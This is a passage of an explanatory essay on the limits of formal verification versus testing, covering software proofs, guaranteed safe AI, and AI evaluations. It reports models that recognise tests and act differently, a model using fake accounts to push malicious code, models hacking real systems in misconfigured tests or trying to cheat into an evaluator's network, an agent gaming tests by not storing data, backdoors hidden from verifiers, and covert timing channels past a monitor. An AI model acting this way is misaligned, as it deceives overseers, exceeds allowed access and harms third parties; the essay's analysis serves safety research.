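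The theorems apply only to programs that run a single thread, have all their code in one file and use a fixed amount of memory. The model doesn't cover code that loads while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem is about the patched version, so it gives no assurance to people who still use the old one. Most phones and laptops don't have RISC-V processors, and the same source code compiled for a phone is a different program. Unless somebody proves the two programs equivalent, the phone's user has to trust a compiler.

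EconoTimes adds that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Lim and his colleagues set out to show how much a proof can leave unchecked.

### A true theorem about a faulty library

They work at the National University of Singapore, in a group that has done research on fuzzing for a decade. Their example is a made-up library with three functions. *Open* takes a block of data and returns a handle, a small record that the caller passes to later functions. The handle stores the data, their length *cap*, and the position *pos* that the caller has reached, which starts at 0. *Close* discards the handle. *Read* is supposed to copy the next *len* bytes into the caller's buffer, or as many as are left. In outline, it works like this:

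1. If *pos* ≥ *cap*, nothing is left, so return 0.
2. If *len* > *cap*, reduce *len* to *cap*.
3. Copy *len* bytes, starting at *pos*.
4. Add *len* to *pos* and return *len*.

Step 2 is wrong because it limits *len* to the length of the whole block instead of the number of bytes that remain, *cap* − *pos*.

The fuzz harness opens a handle on the bytes the fuzzer supplies, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the handle. The table traces this harness on two inputs, then an ordinary program that reads a 64-byte block 40 bytes at a time. Byte numbers start at 0.

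| Program | Length of block | *pos* before the read | *len* requested | *len* after step 2 | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, short input | 30 | 0 | 64 | 30 | 0 to 29 |
| Harness, long input | 100 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 to 63 |
| Ordinary program, first read | 64 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 to 39 |
| Ordinary program, second read | 64 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 79 |

The last read goes 16 bytes past the end of the block. It may crash the program or give the caller whatever data lies next in memory, such as part of a password.

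In the harness, *pos* is always 0 when *read* begins. Since *cap* − 0 = *cap*, the faulty step and the correct one give the same result. The harness therefore works for every input, and OSS-Verify could prove it. The proof and the models of the processor and Linux contain no mistakes. But the theorem is about a program that reads once, and the library's users will read more than once, because functions of this kind are normally used to read in pieces until nothing is left.

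A fuzzer with the same harness would never find this fault either, so the example is no argument for going back to testing. Anthropic and Theorem removed one limit of the test, its small sample of inputs, but kept the other, which is that it covers only one way of using the library. Someone who sees the label "verified" could easily think they had removed both.

An invented library can show that such a gap is possible, but not how often real bugs fall in one. Lim and colleagues provide some evidence from 29 of the 32 projects whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had published. On average, the fuzz harness contained only 22.1% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. The theorems do not cover the rest. The group also wrote broader harnesses, and fuzzing with them revealed new bugs, although the paper gives no count.

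### A harness for every legal use

Calling the functions in random order does not solve this, because some orders misuse the library. A program that reads from a handle it has already closed may well crash through its own fault. If such calls were included, "never crashes" would be false even for good libraries.

Lim and colleagues propose what they call a verification harness, which allows every use of the library that follows its rules and no others. The harness reads the input as a list of instructions, in which each pair of bytes selects a function and an argument, and skips any call that would break a rule. Every input therefore represents a program that follows the rules, so a theorem about all inputs applies to all such programs.

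AI agents work out the rules from the library's code and documentation. For the example they find two rules about order. A program may read only while a handle is open, and it may have only one handle open at a time and close only that one. They also find three rules about data: the program must check that *open* succeeded, must not reuse a closed handle, and must not ask for more bytes than its buffer can hold. The agents write the rules about order in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The first rule becomes

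¬read **W** open ∧ **G**(close → **X**(¬read **W** open)).

**G** means "at every step", **X** means "at the next step", and *p* **W** *q* means that *p* holds until *q* happens, or forever if *q* never happens. So no read comes before the first *open*, and after each *close* no read comes until the next *open*.

With this harness, "never crashes" is false for the faulty library, because one input opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes twice. Correcting step 2 makes the theorem true, but proving it takes more work than with the old harness, which made only three calls. The new harness can make any number of calls, so a prover cannot follow them one by one and needs an invariant, in this case *pos* ≤ *cap*.

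Suppose the invariant holds before a read. If *pos* = *cap*, the function returns at step 1 and changes nothing. Otherwise, the corrected step 2 ensures that *len* ≤ *cap* − *pos*, so the new position, *pos* + *len*, is at most *cap*. The invariant still holds, and the function reads no byte beyond the end. With the faulty step 2, the proof fails at that step, because it ensures only that *len* ≤ *cap*, which would allow a new position as high as 2·*cap* − 1.

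Real libraries are much harder. Their invariants have to describe linked structures in memory and which code is responsible for each buffer, and OSS-Verify would require the proof at the level of machine instructions. Lim and his colleagues have not proved any of their harnesses. They published them as challenges for others and reported the share of each library's functions that the harnesses reach.

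| Library | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| cgif (writes GIF images) | 100% | 100% |
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 (compression) | 33.3% | 100% |
| leptonica (image processing) | 10.2% | 97.5% |
| cJSON (reads JSON data) | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish (web cache) | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The percentages don't measure the order of calls. The cgif harness contains every function but may call them in one fixed order. The group also left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review harnesses that large. This is a serious gap because much internet traffic depends on such libraries.

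Even the short harness that the paper prints as an example does not cover every legal use. It never has two handles open, although the paper elsewhere counts programs with several handles as legal. A single byte sets the length of each block, so no block exceeds 255 bytes. The harness takes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so it never reads exactly 64 bytes, whereas the original fuzz harness always did. A fault that needs two open handles or a full buffer could therefore go undetected even after the proof is finished. The group may have simplified the harness to fit the page, and the gaps are easy to fix once somebody notices them. But they appear in print even though the group was writing about this very problem and had used both AI and human reviewers.

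### Cheap proofs and the cost of knowing what to prove

When a proof took years, people could reasonably think of it as the hard part. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would change this by making verification vastly cheaper. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Events since then have largely supported his view of the effort that proofs take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, mostly on its own. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The proof has 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code,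 compared with about 19 for seL4.

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line that a schoolchild can understand, but software seldom comes with such a simple statement of what to prove. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions, with over three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines and reports that the theorem concerns a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole Signal library. The proof covers more than crashes, but the harness again determines how much of the software it covers.

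In a popular example, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, welcome the fixes in *The proof is in the spec* but say that such a run doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?" They think the bottleneck is now choosing the specification, model and assumptions.

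A requirement can also be so obvious that nobody writes it down. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests. A proof that it never crashes would not have revealed the problem, because a database that stores nothing has fewer ways to crash.

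One way to get specifications right is to leave them to people. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for parts of liblzma, a compression library. Agents worked on the proofs in 1,595 sessions, and people kept the final say over the models and specifications. This takes time from experts, who are scarce. Volunteers and companies verifying the Rust language's standard library faced this shortage. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the number of handwritten specifications stopped growing around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. A tool that generates harnesses automatically then took over much of the work.

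People can also test a specification before they prove anything with it. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice CPython, the usual program for running it, defines what Python code means. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had an AI model translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including arithmetic that wraps round past 2<sup>64</sup>, the sort of detail the first proof of the midpoint program left out. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

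Anthropic did something similar in the same project as OSS-Verify. Claude wrote a program that runs part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. No proof could establish that the description matched Python itself, so the company ran 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. OpenNET reports that 99.95% gave the same result. The remaining 850 or so involved known special cases. It was sensible to use proof to check the program against the description and random tests to check the description against Python.

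### A bug report and a claim of verification

Alperen Keles, a software researcher who writes about both testing and proof, thinks the word "verified" has itself become a problem. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), he says he believes people who report a bug, but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified. A person can read, understand and try out a bug report, whereas a claim of verification depends on definitions, models of the thing under study and the proof software, all of which are hard to check. A mistake in any of them can undo the whole proof.

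For a long time, readers relied on researchers' reputations. They assumed that people who had spent years on a proof would not have proved something trivial, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is far too much for experts to review in the same way. He wants people to stop using the phrase, to say which properties of which system they have proved, and to list what they still take on trust. He gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit for stating these limits in their announcements.

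His advice about wording is sound, and the library that reads once illustrates why. His contrast with testing is less fair than it looks, because he compares a failed test with a finished proof. The counterpart of a finished proof is a test campaign that found nothing. Someone who hears that a library survived a year of fuzzing also has to ask what the harness did and what would have counted as a failure, as well as which inputs the fuzzer tried, a question that a proof makes unnecessary. Failed proofs, like failed tests, often lead to an input that anyone can run, as the hundreds of bugs from OSS-Verify show.

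Supporters of proof also reply that proof reduces what people must review to a short list. Axiom, a company that verifies software with AI agents, asks people to review the specification and the translation of the code into Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the rest. For OSS-Verify, the list is the harness and the exact theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq and the computer it runs on. The list excludes the 600,000 lines of proof. It also excludes the compiler and the definition of the C language, because the theorems are about compiled programs.

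Keles accepts that this shortens the list but says the remaining list is still huge. Its entries can also contain mistakes. Agents verifying xv6 found 11 bugs in the operating system and another in the standard mathematical model of RISC-V. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes reports fuzzing a verified Lean program and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. Still, many projects can share one processor model, as they share a proof checker, and each project gives people another chance to find the model's mistakes.

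The harness is different because each library needs its own. The one in the Singapore example has nine lines, all correct, but it is missing a second read. A reviewer would notice this only if she knew how other programs use the library. So the short list saves a lot of reading, but the part that remains needs a reader who knows what the software is for. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right in 1979 that this step is informal, but they did not foresee that it might become most of the reviewer's work.

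### From crashes to harm

The arguments about OSS-Verify at least start from an agreed idea of failure. A crash is a fact about the state of a machine, and software can detect it without human judgment. Many faults are less clear, even in ordinary software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the implicit rules about how it should work. A web shop that shows one customer another customer's orders has such a bug. Automated tools rarely notice these bugs because nothing crashes. To detect the one in the web shop, somebody first has to state that customers may see only their own orders.

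Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple job that engineers can define mathematically, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose quality depends on taste and on who sits in it. In his view, the closer software comes to its users, the harder it is to say what makes it correct. Harm from an AI system usually happens at the user's end.

Some rules for AI systems are as exact as "never crashes". A developer can require that an AI agent never writes a file outside a certain folder, or never spends more than $50. The software that carries out the agent's commands can enforce such a rule, and a proof that it does holds whatever the model does, like the proof about the drone and the fence. The agent can still write a fraudulent letter inside the permitted folder, or spend $40 on something dangerous. The proof shows only that the rule is kept, so somebody has to argue separately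 that keeping it prevents the harm.

Evaluations of AI models can miss failures in the same way as the harness that reads once. An evaluator chooses the tools, the instructions and the length of the conversation. A chatbot's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, much as the result of *read* depends on *pos*. A model that refuses a dangerous request in the first message may agree to it in the twentieth. Single-message tests will miss this no matter how many are run, just as feeding more bytes to the old harness would not help.

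The Singapore group's remedy is hard to apply to AI. Their harness leaves out illegal uses because a crash is then the caller's fault. AI developers cannot leave out misuse, because it is one of their main worries. Attackers will not follow the terms of service, so developers would have to cover every possible use. They would also need a way to detect failures. In OSS-Fuzz, an automatic check stops the program at the first bad memory access, but in an AI evaluation a person or another model has to judge whether an answer was harmful, and that judgment may be wrong even for a single test.

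Evaluators get stronger evidence when a model fails a safety test than when it passes one. If a model breaks into a practice network, an expert can study the log and repeat the attack, so the result is as strong as a bug report. A model that doesn't break in has passed the test, and the result is only as strong as any other passed test.

### What each result entitles people to say

The first four rows of the table are about the example library, and the last two are about AI models. The fourth row assumes that somebody has corrected the fault and completed the proof.

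| Result | What people may say | What a doubter has to check |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test | This input makes this program read past the end of its data | The test, by running it again |
| A year of fuzzing without a crash | The program that reads once survived every input the fuzzer tried | The harness, and which inputs the fuzzer tried |
| A proof about the fuzz harness | No input under 64 MB crashes the program that reads once, as modelled | The harness, the models of the processor and Linux, and the proof checker |
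| A proof about the verification harness | No program that the harness allows can crash the library, as modelled | The same, and whether the harness allows every legal program |
| An evaluation in which a model does something dangerous | The model can do this with these tools | The record of what it did |
| An evaluation in which it does not | The grader saw nothing dangerous in these trials | The trials, the tools, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, and the grader |

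When a test and a proof use the same harness, the proof supports the stronger claim, provided that the models and the checker are right. But a test that uses a different harness can be worth more than the proof. The theorem about every input under 64 MB could not have revealed the fault in the library, but a single test that read a 100-byte block in pieces of 40 would have found it, because the third read runs 20 bytes past the end.

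## Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The theorem about the library that reads once was true, but it covered only callers who use the library the way the harness does. Nobody had written down the assumption that all callers would. Every argument that a system is safe depends on some unwritten assumptions, and supporters of proof and supporters of testing deal with them differently.

When a verifier doesn't know something, she writes a premise wide enough to be true. Wider premises are safer, but they reduce performance and eventually make a guarantee impossible. In the drone example she did not know the wind, so she allowed any push of up to 1 metre. If she doubts that figure, she can raise it to 2 metres. The drone could then get from the 95-metre mark to 95 + 3 + 2 = 100 metres, which is the fence. She therefore has to move the mark back to 94 metres, and the drone loses some of its room.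 If the wind can push the drone faster than the 3 metres a second it can fly, no mark works and there is no proof.

A tester exposes the system to many conditions and hopes that the ones she doesn't know about turn up. If a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, for a reason nobody has thought of, a laboratory that runs 20,000 realistic conversations has only an 18% chance of seeing the failure. The developer can then release the chatbot to 1% of its users. If those users hold two million conversations a day, the failure will happen about 20 times a day, compared with 2,000 after a full release. This staged release finds problems that nobody predicted, but users meet them first. It also requires that monitoring be good enough to notice the failures and that somebody can undo the damage.

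### Does a proof only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects to how supporters of guaranteed safe AI handle the unknown. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about a million users, and says he quite likes formal verification. But he sees gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. He doesn't think a world model closes the last gap. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says, because somebody now has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

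Andrew Dickson made a similar case at greater length in 2024. He wrote that any guarantee would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain programming errors, but that guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson also argued that predicting the physical world requires detailed data about its starting state, and that such data are often impossible to collect.

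Nora Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. But she argues that a world model has to be sound, which is a much weaker requirement than being exact. A model is sound if all its predictions are true. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49.

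Let *R* be the states that the real system can reach, *M* the states that the world model allows, and *B* the bad states. The model is sound if *R* ⊆ *M*. If the model is sound and the verifier proves that *M* and *B* have no state in common, then *R* and *B* have none in common either. The argument does not require the model to be exact (*M* = *R*). It also does not require precise data about the starting state, because the modeller can begin with a range of possible starting states.

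This is a good answer to the complaint that models are approximate, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that *R* ⊆ *M*. In one of Ammann's examples, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but three imaginary springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann points out, nobody has proved a limit on the error of this simplification. The robot's success shows that the simulation was close to reality, but it doesn't show that the simulation was sound.

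Her second line of defence is the monitor from the 2024 proposal, which hands control to a more cautious backup if the world model turns out to be wrong. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over a step or two later, not that the main controller is safe forever. Each proof covers a few seconds, and the system repeats it while running.

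A safety guarantee depends on premises, so it makes sense to monitor whether they still hold, even with a guarantee. A commenter on the essay, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, thought monitoring was an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The commenter is right, however, that the claim has changed. The claim is now that the system will stay safe while the premises hold, and that the monitor will notice in time if they stop holding. This adds the assumptions that the monitor measures the right things, that it is fast enough, and that the backup works in conditions nobody foresaw.

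The most ambitious example in this exchange is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should need a proof that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and Dickson thinks it would take a simulation of an entire human body. Ammann replies that an over-approximation would be enough. A verifier could examine every pair of one viral protein and one protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. Like most cautious tests, this one would also reject some useful products, in this case gene therapies. Ammann says even this is too hard at present.

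Her clever shortcut establishes that a virus cannot infect people, which is narrower than being safe for them. A virus that wiped out a staple crop would pass. Omohundro, commenting on the essay, interprets the proposal more modestly. In his version, a biosafety board lists permitted sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. That looks feasible, but it moves the biological assumptions from the proof to the board's list, much as Hatfield-Dodds complained. Still, a doubtful assumption is better placed in a short public list than inside a simulation.

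Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances don't grow out of control, such as managing a power grid. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or where the outcome depends on what individual people do. One reader asked how anyone would write a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

Another reader found the beginnings of an answer in Ammann's essay, which suggests that an AI system should have to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The system can then only give the one right answer or decline, so each reply carries at most one bit of information, too little to hide a message in. The reader saw this limit as a way to protect people from manipulation, but noticed that an AI could also send information through how long it takes to reply or how much energy it uses. The argument had left out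 these channels, so a message could get through even if the content of each answer stayed within the one-bit limit.

### A shed full of batteries

A small example shows how far Ammann's reply goes. An AI system charges lead-acid batteries in a shed and controls the fan. The specification is that the air in the shed must stay below 50 °C. According to the world model, the outside air never exceeds 40 °C, the equipment gives off at most 2 kilowatts of heat, and each kilowatt warms the air by at most 4 degrees, with or without the fan. The temperature therefore never exceeds

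40 + 2 × 4 = 48 °C.

The world model is far from exact, since on most days the shed is much cooler than in the model. But if the model is sound, the proof is valid however the AI schedules the charging.

Lead-acid batteries also give off hydrogen as they charge, and air that is more than about 4% hydrogen can explode. One cold night the AI switches off the fan, because batteries work better when they are warm. Hydrogen builds up, a switch sparks, and the shed blows up. The thermometer read 15 °C until the explosion, so the bound held and the monitor did not switch to the backup.

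The same monitor would have detected a different mistake. If each kilowatt actually warmed the air by 7 degrees, the shed could reach 54 °C on a hot day, and the first reading above 48 °C would have shown that the world model was wrong. A monitor can reveal a false statement about something it measures, but it can reveal a missing variable only if that variable changes a measurement before the harm is done.

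Ammann could fairly answer that the specification was bad. It should have required that nobody gets hurt, and guaranteed safe AI requires a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification. A careful modeller who knows nothing about the hydrogen level has to allow any level, including an explosive one. Her proof then fails, which shows her what she needs to find out. But this works only if she has thought to consider hydrogen. If she has defined "hurt" as "burned by hot air", the proof succeeds again.

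Once somebody thinks of hydrogen, the rest is easy. If the batteries release at most 20 litres an hour and the fan brings in at least 5,000 litres of fresh air, the hydrogen levels off at about 20/5,000, or 0.4%, which is a tenth of the dangerous level. The engineer can require the fan to run during charging and prove the new bound. (Even this assumes that the gas mixes evenly, whereas hydrogen rises and can collect under the roof.)

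So the critics are right that somebody has to vouch for a world model's list of variables, but wrong if they think the model has to be exact. Soundness lets the modeller be vague about the value of anything she has included, but it doesn't help with something she forgot. A tester, unlike a verifier, might run a real shed through the winter and find the hydrogen without having thought of it, though she would have to be testing on a cold night and might lose the shed.

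### Where verified systems have failed

Software engineers have enough experience with verified systems to say which of the assumptions behind them tend to be false. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the code of three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. In a distributed system, several computers keep the same data consistent over a network that may lose, delay or repeat messages. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right, which is why researchers had proved them correct.

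| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The protocols that the researchers had proved correct | 0 | – |
| Unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk | 11 | A repeated network packet could leave the data inconsistent |
| The specification | 3 | One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| The verification tools | 2 | A tool could report success after an interruption |

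Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. But in more than eight months of searching, the team found no mistakes in the protocols, even though it looked for them specifically, so the proofs had worked where they applied. Nearly all the bugs arose where verified code relied on an assumption about the code next to it. That boundary is small, so the team could build a tool to test it, which automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

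Compilers show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a fuzzer that writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and checks whether the results behave differently. In three years its creators reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

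One of these compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France had largely proved correct. Csmith found wrong translations in CompCert too, in the unverified part that reads the program. Leroy then extended the proof to cover some of the faulty rules. By early 2011, CompCert was the only one of the compilers in which Csmith could no longer find wrong translations, even after six years of processor time. Leroy and two colleagues later verified the parser.

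Another CompCert problem was in the trusted base. For a program that needed a lot of memory for local variables, the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. On the PowerPC processor, the instruction's 16-bit field for that number cannot hold anything below −32,768. CompCert's description of the processor had left out this limit, much as the first proof about the midpoint program left out the size of whole numbers. In this case the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm. By Donaldson's figures, CompCert has about 32,000 lines of proof and about 4,000 lines that describe the languages involved, and the proof cannot expose a mistake in those 4,000 lines.

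The people who verified seL4 listed their assumptions with unusual care. In their first proof, in 2009, they assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. For some processors, they later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C code. They also proved that the kernel can keep one program's data secret from another, and stated that this theorem did not cover leaks through timing.

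In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read secrets through timing. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can recover data from these traces by measuring how long later reads take. The seL4 proofs relied on a description of the processor that omitted cache timing, so the theorems remained true even though programs on the affected chips could leak data. The developers added defences, and researchers in the same group have since worked on "time protection", which separates programs' use of the caches.

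In this case the assumption was written down, but almost nobody knew how much damage it could cause. An expert can use a written list of assumptions to decide where to look, but a reader who lacks her knowledge may pass over "timing channels excluded".

Neural-network verifiers failed for the same reason as the midpoint program. Computers store most fractions and large numbers with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used this effect to hide a backdoor in a network. The verifier certified the network as safe because its arithmetic lost the small number that opened the backdoor. At about the same time, Jia and Rinard showed that ordinary networks were also vulnerable by finding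 images that a network misclassified although a verifier had proved that it would not.

Developers have fixed part of this. Zombori's group found that adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats their particular attack, and some verifiers now round every bound outwards so that their own rounding cannot make it too tight. But the network also rounds when it runs, and its result can depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász and colleagues, 2025) argues that for this reason no leading verifier its authors knew of could guarantee how a network behaves in use. Hatfield-Dodds goes further, calling conclusions based on exact real numbers "completely irrelevant". That is fair when an opponent has chosen the network, but too strong when the network is nowhere near its limit, because a rounding error then does not change the conclusion.

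The tools that check software also have bugs. Donaldson recounts that researchers used Csmith to test Frama-C, a program for analysing C code, and found fifty bugs. Frama-C in turn exposed mistakes in Csmith, which had been generating programs that broke the rules of C, although its designers had meant to prevent that. Donaldson is not sure how dangerous bugs in verification tools are, and the 2017 figures partly support his doubt, since only two of the 16 bugs were in verification tools.

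### When tests differ from use

Testers rely on one large assumption, that the conditions of the test resemble the conditions of use. A simple calculation shows what happens when they don't. Imagine a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in 0.1% of short conversations and 20% of very long ones. If 1% of the test conversations are very long, the measured failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%.

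If 10% of real conversations are very long, the rate in use is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

or seven times as high. An evaluator who knows about the difference can correct for it, because she has measured both kinds of conversation and only needs the right proportions. If she tested no long conversations at all, no correction is possible. She would report 0.1%, and a hundred times as many tests would give her the same figure with more confidence.

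The worst case of this kind is an AI model that can tell when it is being tested. If it behaves differently when it believes it is in a test, every trial measures its test behavior rather than its behavior in real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

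The figures from late 2026 are higher. Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read some of the model's internal activity. In more than 40% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For three other recent Claude models, the share was about a third. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The two figures measure different things, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does.

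For this reason, the effect on behaviour matters more than the share of transcripts in which a model suspects a test, as cheema (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. There, cheema credits Anthropic with reporting how often this suspicion occurs, but finds little or no estimate of how it changes what the model does, or even in which direction. If a model acts the same either way, the tests remain valid however often it correctly guesses that it is being tested. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage this consistency, but ordinary test results cannot show whether training has achieved it, since they come only from tests.

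A disagreement between AISI and Anthropic shows why it matters whether models behave the same way outside evaluations. During an evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found this model the most aggressive of those they tested and found that newer ones behaved better, but they disagree about why. Better training would be a reassuring explanation, but if the newer models had only become better at recognising evaluations, the results would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

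### Set-up errors

Evaluators also make assumptions about their own equipment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and connected to the open internet.

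This is the reverse of evaluation awareness: the model mistakes the real world for a test. The tests were meant to measure what Claude could do to practice targets, but Claude acted on real targets after being told they were not real. The results are therefore hard to interpret as evidence of how it would behave if it knew the targets were real.

Anthropic also took most of a year to learn that it had made this mistaken assumption about one partner's network, even though it had kept the records it needed. It searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that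 looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Set-up errors can distort a result in either direction. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest practice network, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours. But the models had no security team to evade, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The attacks are still evidence of skill, since the logs show what the models did, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do from the starting point AISI had intended.

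An error in the other direction is more dangerous, because it makes a model look safe. AISI once ran a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had just given up, its failure could easily have been recorded as a lack of ability.

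### Which mistakes come to light

Ammann argues that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that hers at least makes people write them down. The history of verified software largely supports her. Fonseca's team knew what each proof covered and found most of the bugs just outside it. The seL4 developers had said that their proofs did not cover timing years before Spectre. When premises are written down, a reader who doubts one can challenge it without repeating the whole proof.

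A written model can also be compared with other sources. Donaldson's group did this with SPIR-V, a language for graphics processors whose rules for loops and branches had confused engineers for years. The group wrote the rules as a small formal model and compared it with the official text, the test suites, the standard checking program and the opinions of the language's designers. Every disagreement meant that at least one of them was wrong. The work led to simpler rules, now in the official specification, and to corrections in the tests and the checking program. An evaluator's belief that a network is sealed off is not written down in such a model, so nobody can make the same comparison.

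Testing often has the advantage with premises that nobody thought of, because physical causes affect a test whether or not the tester knows about them. Hydrogen collects in her shed just as it does in the customer's, and a compiler bug appears even if she doesn't suspect the compiler. A proof with a missing variable looks the same as a complete one, so people who trust it may stop looking for what was left out. The argument itself may also contain a mistake.

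Testing loses that advantage if the system under test can recognise the test. Unlike hydrogen, a model might behave differently when it is being tested, and then more trials only make the false result look better. Of all the hidden assumptions in these cases, the assumption that behaviour stays the same outside the test is the one whose failure is hardest to notice. A proof about the software around the model doesn't depend on it. That software keeps the drone away from the fence whether or not the network flying it detects a test.

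A hostile model would be a problem for such a proof too, because it would look for whatever the world model left out, as the people who discovered Spectre did with processors. But it would have to find an omission it could exploit in the real world, after people had been able to read and criticise the premises, whereas a model can fool an evaluation just by behaving well for a while.

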